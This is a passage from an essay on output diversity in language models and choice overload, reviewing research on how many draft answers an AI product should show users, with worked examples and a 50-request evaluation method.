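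Some of the sameness comes from the people who rate answers. *Verbalized Sampling* found that in 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, raters tended to prefer the more typical text. If α is the strength of that preference and β is the training pressure, as before, training raises the original probabilities of equally good answers to the power 1 + αβ and rescales them. With α = 0.5 and β = 10, two equally good emails that started at 60% and 40% end up at 92% and 8%.

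Training a model on example answers also reduces variety, even before preference training. In Tulu, a 70-billion-parameter model, variety in poems fell from 45% to 21% when developers trained it on example answers, and then to 11% after preference training. Parikh also found that training on examples caused the largest drop in several open models.

Developers can reverse some of this. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep rare but good answers in the training data or reward novelty directly. In *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), a model wrote 16 different answers in each reply during reinforcement learning. On a path-finding task with 20 correct paths, ordinary training converged on one of them, while the new method kept several in use. It also helped models recover after they had collapsed.

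Models with the same base can differ widely in how often they repeat an answer. According to Parikh, DeepSeek v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, while the later v3.2, built on the same base, did so in only 7. But more variety isn't always better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats both too little variety and too much as faults to correct.

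**Removing near-duplicates.** A system can generate more drafts than it needs and go through them in order, keeping each one only if it differs from every draft already kept. This makes the displayed drafts more varied, but it can't add answers the model never produced. At GPT-4o's rate in *NoveltyBench*, a system would need about ten independent drafts to get three distinct answers, so it makes sense to ask the model for a varied list and then filter it.

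*PopGen* (2026), which generates behaviours for AI agents, found that producing twice as many as needed and then merging them raised quality and kept variety about the same. Producing four times as many added no variety, and under one method reduced it, possibly because the merging step could then drop more of the unusual behaviours in favour of safe ones. If only two distinct drafts remain after filtering, the product should show two.

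### Drawing candidates from several models

Using several models, as Cursor does, adds less variety than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers, and two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page. Parikh found that when models don't give the most popular answer, they usually give the same second choice. When a model's choice of condiment wasn't ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time.

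Liu and colleagues scored each set of answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the highest possible total. On real chatbot requests, the best single model scored 23.8%. Taking half the answers from each of the two best models raised this to 25.6%, but did slightly worse than a single model on a hand-written set of requests. Different models are good at different requests, so picking the best one for each request with hindsight gave 33.0%. The best model is hard to identify in advance, and a program trained to predict it reached only 26.3%.

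*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more theoretical reason to use several providers. Suppose drug companies make medical chatbots, and each chatbot gives good advice except that it favours its owner's drugs. No single chatbot is trustworthy, but if all the relevant companies take part, their biases cancel out on average. The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' preferences, plus a constant, matches the user's preferences to within a small error ε for every action and every state of the world.

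In the simplest version of their model, each provider decides how its chatbot will behave, and the user then picks the one that serves her best on average. In any equilibrium, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned chatbot. If that chatbot would be worth 0.80 to her on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.03, she gets at least 0.74.

To see why, suppose she got less. Any provider could then win her over by offering the perfectly aligned chatbot, but in equilibrium none of them wants to. So every provider must like the present outcome at least as much as the one she would reach with that chatbot, and the weighted average of their preferences must be at least as high for the present outcome. Since that average is within ε of her own preferences for each outcome, she can lose at most 2ε.

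A second version, in which she consults all the chatbots before acting, is closer to a screen with several candidates. The same bound holds if a perfectly aligned chatbot could have taught her which action was best. But both versions assume that she knows how each chatbot behaves and makes the best possible use of its responses, and that providers adjust to win her over, so they guarantee nothing to a user who glances at three drafts that one company shows side by side. The condition also fails if all the models lean the same way. For example, if every provider's model puts slightly too much weight on avoiding conflict, every weighted average of them does too.

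Collina and colleagues tested the condition with 100 simulated providers, which they made by rewording one prompt. Measured against real people's average film ratings, the best weighted combination of models had about 75% less squared error than the best single model, but a plain average did worse than the best single model. Finding the right weights required the human ratings, and a product with such accurate information about its user's preferences could probably write her a suitable email without offering several options.

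### A check on 50 requests

A developer can find out in an afternoon whether a product's candidates really differ. For a product that shows four:

1. Take 50 real requests at random, and generate four candidates for each with exactly the settings that users get.
2. Before reading them, write down which differences would matter to the user, such as how firm an email is or what it asks for.
3. Have someone sort each set of four into groups, putting two candidates together if a user who had read one would gain nothing from the other. Count the groups.
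4. Have the same person score every candidate out of 100 for that user. Compute the variance of the four scores for each request, average these over the 50 requests, and take the square root to get σ. The gain from perfect choosing is about 1.03 × σ.

With 150-word emails, this means reading 30,000 words, which takes about two hours, plus time for sorting and scoring. If the options fall into two groups on average, users are reading about twice as much as they need to. Fifty requests are usually enough to estimate the average to within about 0.3 of a group, which can distinguish two from three but not 2.4 from 2.6.

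The group count and the scores can lead to different conclusions. A firm email and a conciliatory one might both score 70, which suggests that users gain nothing from having a choice, even though half of tenants would want one and half the other. Four versions of the same email might score anywhere from 50 to 80 because some contain mistakes, in which case the developer should have a program pick the best one rather than make the user do it.

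After changing the prompt or the model, the developer should rerun the same 50 requests and compare both the average score and the number of groups. Going from two groups to three isn't worth a ten-point drop in the average score.

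## Whether too many options really put people off

An extra draft never hurts an ideal chooser, who can ignore it, but it may hurt real people. Since 2000, a series of experiments has suggested that people can end up worse off choosing from a long list than from a short one, an effect called choice overload. Other researchers have looked for this effect and not found it, and the two sides still disagree about how common it is.

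The dispute started with *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), in which the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper describe a tasting table they set up in an upscale grocery store, sometimes with 6 exotic jams and sometimes with 24. Everyone who stopped at the table received a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. About 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display, compared with 40% at the smaller one. But 30% of the people who stopped at the smaller display bought a jam, compared with 3% at the larger one. This means that roughly 12% of everyone who walked past the smaller display bought a jam, compared with 2% for the larger one.

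Iyengar and Lepper then ran an experiment with chocolates, which Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) summarise in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* People picked one chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more, but they also found it harder and more frustrating, and they were less satisfied with the chocolate they chose (5.5 on a seven-point scale, against 6.3). Afterwards, everyone could take their payment as money or a box of chocolates. Of those who had chosen from 6, 48% took the chocolates, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30. If the experiment had measured only how much people enjoyed choosing, 30 chocolates would have seemed better.

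In another study, people who had more essay topics to choose from wrote worse essays. The study measured the quality of what people produced, not just how they felt about it.

There are several possible reasons for such results. As options multiply, the best ones tend to get closer in quality. The gap between the best two of ten drafts is, on average, only about half the gap between two drafts, so the tenant faces a harder decision and has a more tempting alternative to regret turning down. She may also expect more from ten drafts than from two. If she foresees all this, she may not bother to choose at all.

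### An average close to zero

Several attempts to repeat the results failed. Scheibehenne ran the jam experiment with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display. Greifeneder found no difference between small and large sets of exotic chocolates in the laboratory, and a version with jelly beans also failed to reproduce the effect. These experiments differed slightly from the originals in culture and procedure, but if such small differences can remove the effect, we can infer very little from the jam study about how people choose in a chat window.

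Scheibehenne and colleagues then collected all the experiments they could find, published or not, that had varied the number of options. They found 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, involving 5,036 people. The smaller sets averaged 7 options and the larger ones 34. To put different outcomes on one scale, they used Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation. Here a positive d means people did worse with more options. The jam study has a d of 0.77 and the chocolate study 0.88.

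The average effect over all 63 was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of one point on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.02 is a loss of a fiftieth of a point.

The average of zero partly reflects large effects in opposite directions cancelling out. After allowing for chance, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.35 across settings, which puts 95% of them between roughly −0.66 and 0.70. More options would therefore help a good deal in some settings and do real damage in others. However, when the team dropped the six highest and six lowest results, most of the unexplained variation disappeared and the average stayed at zero. Much of the disagreement therefore came from a few extreme experiments, some showing strong overload and others the reverse.

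Some of the variation had recognizable causes. People who already knew what they liked tended to benefit from more options. Published experiments showed more overload than unpublished ones, by about 0.27, and later experiments showed less than earlier ones, as one would expect if journals preferred the surprising result, particularly at first. The size of the larger set had no detectable effect, linear or curved. Such an effect would have been the most useful finding for a designer deciding how many options to offer.

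### Conditions that make overload more likely

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2010) objected in the same issue of the *Journal of Consumer Research*. In *Choice Overload*, they argued that the overall average combined groups that respond differently. If more options help people who know what they want and hurt people who don't, the effects will cancel out in a study that recruits both, and the average will describe neither group. They also thought it unreasonable to demand conditions that always produce overload, since finding conditions that make it more likely would be enough.

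Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011) wrote in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload* that their original analysis had left out people with prior preferences and people under time pressure, but that the journal's reviewers, one of whom had co-written the comment, had asked them to put these groups back. Without these groups, the average effect over 56 comparisons was still only 0.04. The most favourable subset they tried, which also left out all their own studies, averaged 0.14 over 37 comparisons, with a confidence interval that included zero.

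They also pointed out that even if people with clear preferences benefit from more options, people without them don't necessarily suffer from having more. In 58 of the 63 comparisons, the participants had no strong preferences or expertise, and across those comparisons there was no reliable overload. So being unsure what one wants can't be enough by itself to cause overload.

In 2014 Simonsohn and colleagues tried a different method, the p-curve, which uses only the statistically significant results in a literature. If an effect is real, most of those results should have p-values well below the usual threshold of 0.05. If it isn't, and journals have published the results that were significant by chance, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, count this analysis among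 those that found a general lack of support for choice overload.

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, then published a meta-analysis of their own, with 99 effects from 21 articles. It organises the evidence around four conditions:

- **Task difficulty.** The chooser has little time, for example.
- **Complexity of the set.** The options are hard to compare, or none of them is clearly the best.
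- **Uncertain preferences.** The chooser doesn't know the options well, or doesn't know how to weigh one quality against another.
- **The chooser's goal.** Someone who has to pick one option is in a different position from someone who is just looking around.

Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect of a larger set was significant. This conflicts with the average of zero less than it seems to, because the zero is an average across whatever experiments researchers happened to run, while the later result adjusts for the circumstances of each experiment. A designer needs the adjusted result, provided she can tell in advance which circumstances her users are in.

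Several of the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues had collected show how much the circumstances can matter. In the table, a positive figure again means overload:

| What people chose | Sizes compared | Easier version | d | Harder version | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | 4 and 16 | Had an ideal in mind | −0.36 | Had no ideal in mind | 0.72 |
| Chocolates | 6 and 30 | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |
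| Pencils | 6 and 30 | One attribute each | −0.12 | Six attributes each | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | 6 and 30 | Four attributes each | −0.28 | Nine attributes each | 0.54 |
| Jelly beans | 10 and 50 | Decided to buy, then picked | −0.67 | Picked, then decided whether to buy | 0.22 |

These differences are large, but the groups were small. The time-pressure experiment had 21 people in each version, so a few unusual participants could have changed its result a lot. The evidence about the chooser's goal is weaker than the table might suggest. According to Zhang and Xu, nearly all the studies of it asked people whether they preferred a small set or a large one, which shows what appeals to people but not how they fare afterwards.

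The 2015 analysis also found that four ways of measuring overload were interchangeable: satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice, and likelihood of switching to something else. McShane and Böckenholt reanalyzed the same 99 effects in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload* (published in 2017, though Cambridge University Press put it online in January 2025). Their statistical model accounts for dependence between results from the same paper or the same group of people. They found that overload varied substantially with the measure as well as with the four conditions, and that the two may interact. Because they used the same data, their study doesn't independently confirm the earlier evidence. Still, it gives product teams a reason not to rely on a satisfaction rating alone, since users might be just as satisfied but still put off sending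 the email.

### A turning point that moves

Zhang and Xu think both sides were asking the wrong question. Most experiments compare one small set with one large set and measure whether people did better or worse, as if each extra option had the same effect as the last. But people generally prefer some choice to none, so if overload exists at all, satisfaction must rise at first and fall later as options are added. On a graph, this is an inverted U with the turning point at the top.

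An inverted U appears whenever each extra option adds less benefit than the last but takes no less effort to consider. In the earlier example, where drafts vary with a spread of 10 points, the second draft adds 5.6 points, the third 2.8 and the fourth 1.8. If the effort of reading a draft cancels out 2 points, the tenant does best with three drafts. If it cancels out only 1 point, because the drafts are short or she reads fast, the turning point moves to six.

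Zhang and Xu expect this kind of movement. They expect people who know a product well to have a turning point at a higher number of options, because they can assess more options before it becomes tiring. Time pressure should lower the turning point. An obviously superior option should raise it, because adding inferior options then doesn't make the choice harder. Someone who is only browsing probably has a flatter curve, so the number of options matters less.

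Their evidence comes from the disagreement between experiments. Suppose that satisfaction rises by one point with each option up to the turning point and falls by one point with each option after it. In one setting the turning point is 8, and in another it is 12. Experiments that compare different pairs of sizes would then find:

| Sizes compared | Turning point at 8 | Turning point at 12 |
|---|---|---|
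| 2 and 6 | 4 points better | 4 points better |
| 8 and 12 | 4 points worse | 4 points better |
| 16 and 20 | 4 points worse | 4 points worse |

Experiments with very small or very large sets of options agree with each other, while those with medium-sized sets contradict each other. This suggests that the number at which extra options start to put people off varies between experiments. If that number were fixed and only the steepness of the curve varied, experiments near it would all find almost no effect, and results would disagree more further away. If more options had a steady effect, good or bad, results would vary about equally at every set size.

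Zhang and Xu sorted the effects in the 2015 dataset by the average size of the two choice sets compared, leaving out three articles whose measure didn't fit, and measured how much the results varied. They varied most when the average was 10 to 12 options. The standard deviation of the effect size d was 0.25 for averages around 5, reached 1.74 around 12, and fell to about 0.5 by 15. The peak remained when they corrected for the difference between the two set sizes and when they left out individual studies. They conclude that choice overload is real and that its turning point varies by setting.

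The argument is clever, and it explains how a literature could contain both strong overload and strong benefits. But few experiments test each number of options, so my first reaction is to give the argument less weight than the paper does.

Researchers also didn't choose their assortment sizes at random. The experiment with 4 and 16 chocolates, an average of 10, was designed to compare people who had an ideal in mind with people who had none. If researchers mostly made such comparisons at middling sizes, results would vary most there, even if the same comparisons would have produced just as much variation at other sizes.

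The range of 10 to 12 is the midpoint between two assortment sizes, such as 6 and 16, for goods like chocolates. It marks where experiments disagree, not where people are happiest, so it isn't a recommended number of options either.

Moser and colleagues (2017) sent 611 people to an online chocolate shop that displayed 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 chocolates and asked how satisfied they were with their choice. Average satisfaction was highest between 24 and 50 chocolates, which looks like an inverted U, but the conventional tests found no significant overload. With about 100 people per page, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect. But the results make a drop as large as the one at the jam table seem unlikely, at least for people choosing chocolates from pictures on a web page.

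### How the usual test can miss overload

Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2026), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, have a different explanation for the weak results. Many experiments count how often people take the default option, which at the jam table meant buying nothing, and report overload only if people take it more often when offered the larger set. But a larger set should make people take the default less often, because more people will find something they like. An experiment can therefore find no change in how often people take the default, or even a small drop, when the larger set has put many people off.

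They illustrate this with the jam study. About 12% of passers-by bought from the six jams. If each jam has the same independent chance of appealing to a shopper, that chance is about 2%, and the share who should buy from 24 jams is

1 − 0.88^(24/6) ≈ 40%

By the usual test, the large display would show overload only if sales fell below 12%. If 20% of passers-by had bought from it, it would have looked like a success, even though that is half as many buyers as expected.

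The 40% depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which Dean and colleagues call strong. If 85% of shoppers would never buy exotic jam, and four in five of the other 15% would find one to buy among six, sales would also be 12%, but 24 jams could never sell to more than 15%. The usual test would then be only slightly too lenient. So the criticism is right in principle, but how much overload the old experiments missed depends on how people's tastes overlap, and most of those experiments didn't collect enough data to show that.

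More data can replace the assumption. Suppose a chatbot offers tenants a warm, a courteous or a cold draft, and the default is to keep their own wording. When tenants see only one draft, 20% use it, whichever draft it is. When they see any two, 40% use one of them. The three drafts must then appeal to three separate groups, because any overlap would put the figure for a pair below 40%. At least 60% of tenants should therefore use a draft when they see all three. If only 45% do, adding the third draft has put people off, even though 45% is higher than the figure for any smaller set.

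To see whether such comparisons could find overload that the usual test misses, Dean and colleagues recruited 2,000 people online and analysed the choices of the 1,832 who passed a comprehension quiz, finished the experiment and left usable data. Each question offered a default worth 7 points, which was already selected at the top of the screen. Each point was worth 50 cents. The alternatives came from a pool of 12 sums written out in words, such as "three plus zero plus nine minus two", and each was worth its total in points. Two were worth more than the default, one the same and nine less. Everyone saw the default with all 12 alternatives, and also with nine of the 78 possible sets of one or two alternatives.

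On average, people kept the default 71% of the time in the small sets and 22% in the full set, which by the usual test shows no sign of overload. But 55 of the 78 small sets contained nothing better than the default, so keeping it was the right decision, whereas the full set always contained two better options. The fair comparison is with the small sets that included a better option. In 15 of the small sets, people kept the default significantly less often than in the full set, and five of these differences remained significant after a strict correction for making 78 comparisons. Dean and colleagues estimate that, if people had chosen consistently, at most about 10% would have kept the default in the full set, less than half the actual 22%.

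People also showed signs of overload with only two alternatives beside the default. They kept the default more often than their choices from the one-alternative sets could explain. A model in which overload appears only at 12 alternatives didn't fit the data (p = 0.005), while one in which it can start at two did (p = 0.65). This finding is especially relevant to a chatbot that shows two or three drafts, but it is fragile. When Dean and colleagues repeated the analysis with half the participants, they could no longer reject the model in which overload appears only at 12 alternatives.

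Dean and colleagues say they built the task to provoke overload, to see whether their tests could detect it. Working out a dozen sums is tedious, and the default required no work. The best option was worth $1.50 more than the default, but only one of each person's ten questions counted for payment, so finding it was worth 15 cents on average. Giving up may have been sensible. Dean and colleagues accept that, but would still call it choice overload because their definition covers what people do, whatever their reasons. When they applied their tests to an earlier experiment with six lotteries, they found no overload, perhaps because its default was obviously worse than the alternatives.

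For AI products, the experiment supports a short list of drafts when the system can identify the best one, because adding eleven others may make the user less likely to use it. It supports a longer list when the system can't, because a set of one or two drafts will often contain nothing worth having, as most of the small sets in the experiment did.

### From jams to a few long drafts

Almost none of this research used sets the size of a chatbot's. In the meta-analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues, only three of the 63 comparisons had a larger set of 12 options or fewer:

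| What people chose | Sizes compared | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various products | 3 and 10 | 69 | 0.48 |
| Red wine | 3 and 12 | 280 | −0.08 |
| Chocolates | 3 and 12 | 60 | −0.17 |

The comparison with a positive figure comes from Haynes (2009), who found overload only when he limited the time people had to decide. The other two figures are slightly negative. The jam study, in which six jams was the size that worked, is therefore not a good reason to show two drafts instead of four.

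On the other hand, a draft takes much more effort to assess than a jam. An older theory, information overload, measures the burden by multiplying the number of options by the number of attributes that describe each one. The pencil and MP3 player experiments support something like this, since 30 options did harm only when each came with a long description. Six 150-word emails come to 900 words, and the tenant has to pick out the relevant attributes herself, such as the tone, the deadline and the threat of legal action. The turning point could therefore be well below the number of options in the shop experiments. But nobody has worked out how many words of email equal one attribute of a pencil, so we can't calculate the turning point for emails from this research.

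The four conditions are more useful because a designer can check them against a particular request. Nearly all of them suggest that the tenant would struggle with many options. She has had no heating for nine days and is in a hurry. Her drafts differ in several ways at once, and none is clearly the best. She doesn't know how firm she wants to be, and she needs to end up with one email. A programmer who asks for a function and has automatic tests would find it much easier to choose, since the tests can show which candidates work. It would make sense to offer him more candidates than her, even though her preferences are harder for the system to guess. People who could gain most from seeing a range of answers are often also the most likely to find it a burden.

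Most shoppers at the jam table walk away, and they lose nothing by it. The tenant has already decided to email her landlord, and if she rejects every draft she has to write the email from scratch. That puts her closer to the people who decided to buy jelly beans before picking a kind, who did better with 50 kinds than with 10. If she is overloaded, she is more likely to take the first draft without reading the rest than to send nothing. An experiment that counts only how many people used a draft wouldn't detect this.

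In a 2022 survey across six countries, Reutskaja and colleagues found that people reported having too little choice more often than too much. Sethuraman and colleagues' meta-analysis of the range of goods that shops carry, published the same year, is further evidence against treating overload as the normal case. In sales data that Scheibehenne and colleagues reviewed, cutting the number of products sometimes raised sales, but often lowered them or made no difference. These findings mean that a single answer isn't automatically the safe choice, but they don't show that a chatbot should offer more drafts, since comparing drafts takes more reading than choosing products in a shop.

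There is little reason to expect many users to give up when offered two to four drafts, unless they are rushed or have an easy default to fall back on. Overload is quite plausible with eight or ten long texts, but the case for a shorter list hardly depends on it, because the tenth draft adds too little to be worth reading even for a user who doesn't feel overwhelmed.

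## How people respond when an AI offers few or many options

Experiments in which a computer program supplies the options are closer to the tenant's case than a table of jams is, and several compare small numbers of options, such as one, two and three. The number of options that worked best ranged from two products in a sales message to seventy places in a list of travel tips. Much of this variation is probably due to what people had to do with the options and whether they had asked for any.

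### Options that nobody asked for

The largest of these experiments involved 1.6 million customers on the shopping sites of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer. Long, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems*, varied the number of products in an automatic message sent to customers who had asked a seller about a product and hadn't bought it within five minutes. The experiment ran for two months in 2020, and each message showed one, two, three or four products, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*. The product the customer had asked about always came first, and an algorithm chose similar ones to go with it.

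Customers were most likely to buy when the message showed two products. When it showed three or four, they were less likely to buy and less likely to click on anything. Long and colleagues attribute as much as 64% of the fall in purchases to customers not clicking through to a product page.

The researchers suspect that people expect to regret a wrong choice, see that avoiding one would take work, and so put off choosing. The fall was larger for expensive products, and larger for beauty products, electronics and food than for clothes. It was also larger on working days than at weekends, which fits the earlier evidence that people in a hurry are more prone to overload.

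The customers hadn't asked for the sales message, lost nothing by ignoring it, and would have had to spend money to buy. The tenant, by contrast, has asked for an email, is already looking at the screen and still has no heating. She is unlikely to leave the drafts unopened, so the biggest part of the effect may not apply to her. But at least 36% of the fall came after the click, among people who had started looking and then didn't buy, and that part could well apply to someone comparing drafts. A draft also takes longer to assess than a product recommendation, so a third one could be a greater burden for her than it was for the shoppers.

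The result applies more directly to AI features that make offers unprompted, such as phrases that pop up while someone is writing. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) tested such a feature on 156 people, who each wrote four short emails, one without suggestions and the others with one, three or six suggested phrases. Phrases of up to four words appeared at the cursor whenever the writer paused for a quarter of a second. They came from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model far weaker than any in use today, so their quality is only of historical interest. However, few other experiments have tested so many different numbers of suggestions on the same people.

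| | None | One | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from which the writer accepted and kept a phrase | | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Time to find and accept a phrase | | 2.4 s | 4.0 s | 5.5 s |
| Accepted phrases that the writer then edited | | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Suggested words per email | | 14.7 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Time per email | 196 s | 188 s | 209 s | 247 s |
| Writers who called the number "just right" | | 34% | 62% | 44% |

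Offering three phrases instead of one raised acceptance by half and added 21 seconds per email. Offering six instead of three added another 38 seconds, and the finished emails contained slightly fewer suggested words. Only the slowdown with six phrases was statistically significant, compared with either one phrase or none. Emails took about a quarter longer to write with six suggestions than with none.

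The last three phrases in lists of six seem to have added so little because most of the picks there replaced picks among the first three. In lists of three, writers picked the first phrase 7.3% of the time, the second 5.6% and the third 4.0%, for a total of 16.9%. In lists of six, they picked one of the first three 12.7% of the time and one of the last three 5.4%, for a total of 18.1%. (These figures pool all the lists, so they don't quite match the averages in the table.) Some of the replacements were presumably improvements, since writers edited accepted phrases a little less often with lists of six. But many writers would have found something acceptable among the first three without having to read three more.

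The average combines two groups that responded differently. Native English speakers were no more likely to accept a phrase when offered six than when offered three. Non-native speakers, who made up 60% of the participants, gained more from each increase, although they also took longer to choose from six. Writers who are unsure how an English email should sound can learn more from extra phrasings than those who could have written them unaided.

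Buschek and colleagues conclude that offering several suggestions slows writers down but helps them find ideas. The slowdown is better established than the help with ideas. About 22% of participants mentioned inspiration in their comments, and people accepted more suggestions from longer lists. But the number of suggestions did not significantly affect whether writers felt they had used words they wouldn't have come up with themselves.

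The researchers had also asked 30 other people how many suggestions they wanted. The median answer was three after they wrote an email with four suggestions, and four after they wrote a second email in which they could set the number anywhere up to 20. Buschek and colleagues warn that these people may have been choosing numbers familiar from phone keyboards and the study's starting point of four. Still, the later participants, who could not change the number, also liked three best.

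### Options on request

In a later experiment from the same research group, *Choice Over Control* (Dang, Goller and colleagues, 2023), 129 people each wrote five short texts with help from a version of GPT-3, spending about five minutes on each text. One version of the editor offered no suggestions. The others offered one or three ways to continue the text, but only when the writer pressed the Tab key. Half of these versions also let the writer type an instruction such as "suggest a cocktail".

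When writers asked for suggestions, they accepted one 55% of the time if they saw a single option and 74% of the time if they saw three. Both rates are far above the 10% to 19% for phrases that appeared without a request. The newer model and different task may explain part of the gap, but people who ask for help usually want it. This is another reason to be careful about applying the Alibaba result to a chatbot.

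People also found the single suggestion less helpful and more distracting than the list of three, felt less in control with it, and said they had to edit more. In their final comments, 75 people said they preferred several suggestions and 23 preferred one. Those who preferred several mostly said they were more likely to find one that fitted. Those who preferred one tended to find it more intuitive, and a few were glad not to have to decide.

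The layout changed along with the number of suggestions, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of number. A single suggestion appeared inside the text, highlighted in green, while three appeared in a separate list. Some of the distraction may have come from seeing green words in the middle of a sentence. But writers with a single suggestion could press Tab again to replace it, and consecutive presses counted as one occasion. Even though they could see several options in turn, they accepted suggestions less often than writers who saw three together.

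Letting people type an instruction raised acceptance of single suggestions from 45% to 65%. That is a large part of the gain from the longer list, which suggests that a system can sometimes learn more about what the user wants instead of showing her more options. But writing instructions takes effort. People typed one for only about a fifth of their requests, and some complained that it interrupted their writing. A chatbot helping the tenant could ask whether she wants to sound friendly or firm, which takes her a second to answer, and then write one email.

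In a study by Dang and colleagues, writing took 281 seconds without suggestions, 305 with one and 306 with three. The difference between three and none was significant, but among the versions with suggestions, the number offered made no significant difference. These times are little help in judging how much a longer list slows writing, because everyone was told to write for about five minutes and did so.

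Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested three-sentence story ideas, which are longer than phrases and half-sentences but still far from a complete draft. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some writers had no AI help, some could request one idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people, who weren't told which writers had used AI, then rated the stories for novelty and "usefulness", meaning how well the story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book.

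| Improvement over stories written without AI | One idea allowed | Up to five allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, all writers | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Usefulness, all writers | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Novelty, less creative writers | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| Usefulness, less creative writers | 5.5% | 11.5% |

Access to five ideas was clearly better than access to one for usefulness. The gains went to people who had scored low on an earlier creativity test, and the most creative writers gained very little from either one idea or five.

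Writers who received AI ideas rated their own stories about the same as writers who received none, although readers could tell the difference. A product team relying on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the extra ideas were useless. Similarly, the tenant may be as content with a mediocre email as with a good one until the landlord replies.

Writers in the "up to five" group requested 2.55 ideas on average, and only 24 of the 98 took all five. The experiment randomized how many ideas people could request, but they chose how many to read. It therefore can't show whether the fourth and fifth ideas helped, since people who kept asking may have been more stuck or more ambitious than the others. It also had little chance of finding overload, because anyone who had read enough could stop. This weakens the evidence about large sets, but being able to stop is useful in a product. An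 "another one" button lets users choose how many drafts to read, though they have to wait for each new one and never see them side by side.

Offering each writer more AI ideas did little to make the stories more varied. Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to measure how similar each story was to the others in its group. Similarity rose with AI ideas, by 10.7% of the range of scores among stories written without AI when writers could get one idea, and by 8.9% when they could get up to five. This is consistent with GPT-4 giving different writers much the same few ideas.

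### Long lists that people only had to rate

*Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim et al., 2023) reports that people like lists of 60 or 70 recommendations if they come from ChatGPT. If people felt the same about drafts, most of the worry about overload would be misplaced. In the first of the paper's five studies, 265 people imagined asking ChatGPT for the most popular songs, then looked at a screenshot of its answer and rated the answer from 1 to 7. They also rated the number of songs from 1 (too small) to 7 (too large), with 4 as optimal.

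| | 3 songs | 10 songs | 20 songs | 30 songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the list | 4.32 | 4.45 | 4.76 | 4.86 |
| Rating of the number (4 is optimal) | 2.88 | 4.25 | 4.74 | 4.70 |

There is modest evidence that satisfaction rose with the number of songs, but the result depends on the statistical test. The overall test, for any difference among the four averages, was not significant (p = 0.19). The trend test, for a straight-line rise, was significant (p = 0.033). It can detect a weaker pattern because it tests for only one. Kim and colleagues had predicted a rise, so the trend test is a fair choice. The difference in satisfaction between 3 songs and 30 was about a third of a standard deviation.

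A second study with 315 people found the same pattern for 3, 30 and 60 songs. Satisfaction rose from 4.74 to 4.97 and then 5.17, again with a significant trend (p = 0.041) and a non-significant overall test. Yet people who saw 60 songs considered the list too long, rating the number of songs at 5.41 when 4 was optimal. This makes sense if the extra songs were no burden, because a person can ignore songs 31 to 60 and still value the list for being thorough.

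The next two studies compared ChatGPT with other sources, using tips for places to visit in Kyoto. People rated how likely they were to visit the recommended places:

| Source | Short list | Medium list | Long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (3, 20 or 70 places) | 4.84 | 5.05 | 5.28 |
| A well-travelled friend (3, 20 or 70) | 5.64 | 5.80 | 5.24 |
| ChatGPT (10 or 60 places) | | 4.93 | 5.05 |
| An online travel agency (10 or 60) | | 5.16 | 4.36 |

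Long lists from the friend and the travel agency did significantly worse than medium ones, but ChatGPT's did not. The evidence that ChatGPT's long lists did better than shorter ones is weak. The improvement from 3 places to 70 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), and satisfaction with ChatGPT's list was almost the same with 10 places (5.00) as with 60 (4.96). The results may mean only that people tolerate a long list from a chatbot more readily than one from a friend.

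Kim and colleagues think this is because people see ChatGPT's longer lists as more accurate. People may also expect a friend to use judgement when recommending places in Kyoto, which a friend who lists 70 hasn't done. Most people in the final study chose the friend over ChatGPT, although the paper describes the study as showing a general preference for ChatGPT. When 251 people chose a source for up to 50 destinations, 15% picked ChatGPT and 69% picked the friend. For up to five destinations, the figures were 7% and 81%.

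The participants didn't actually want songs and never had to pick one or live with the result, so these studies don't show that choosing from 60 options was easy. In the chocolate experiment, by contrast, people offered 30 options were less satisfied with the chocolate they had picked. Kim and colleagues list the imagined scenarios as a limitation. They also ran the studies in February and March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when a long list from a chatbot may still have been impressive in itself.

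Each list also counts as a single candidate, so the studies can help a team decide how long a recommendation list should be, but they are of very little use for setting k.

### Complete answers

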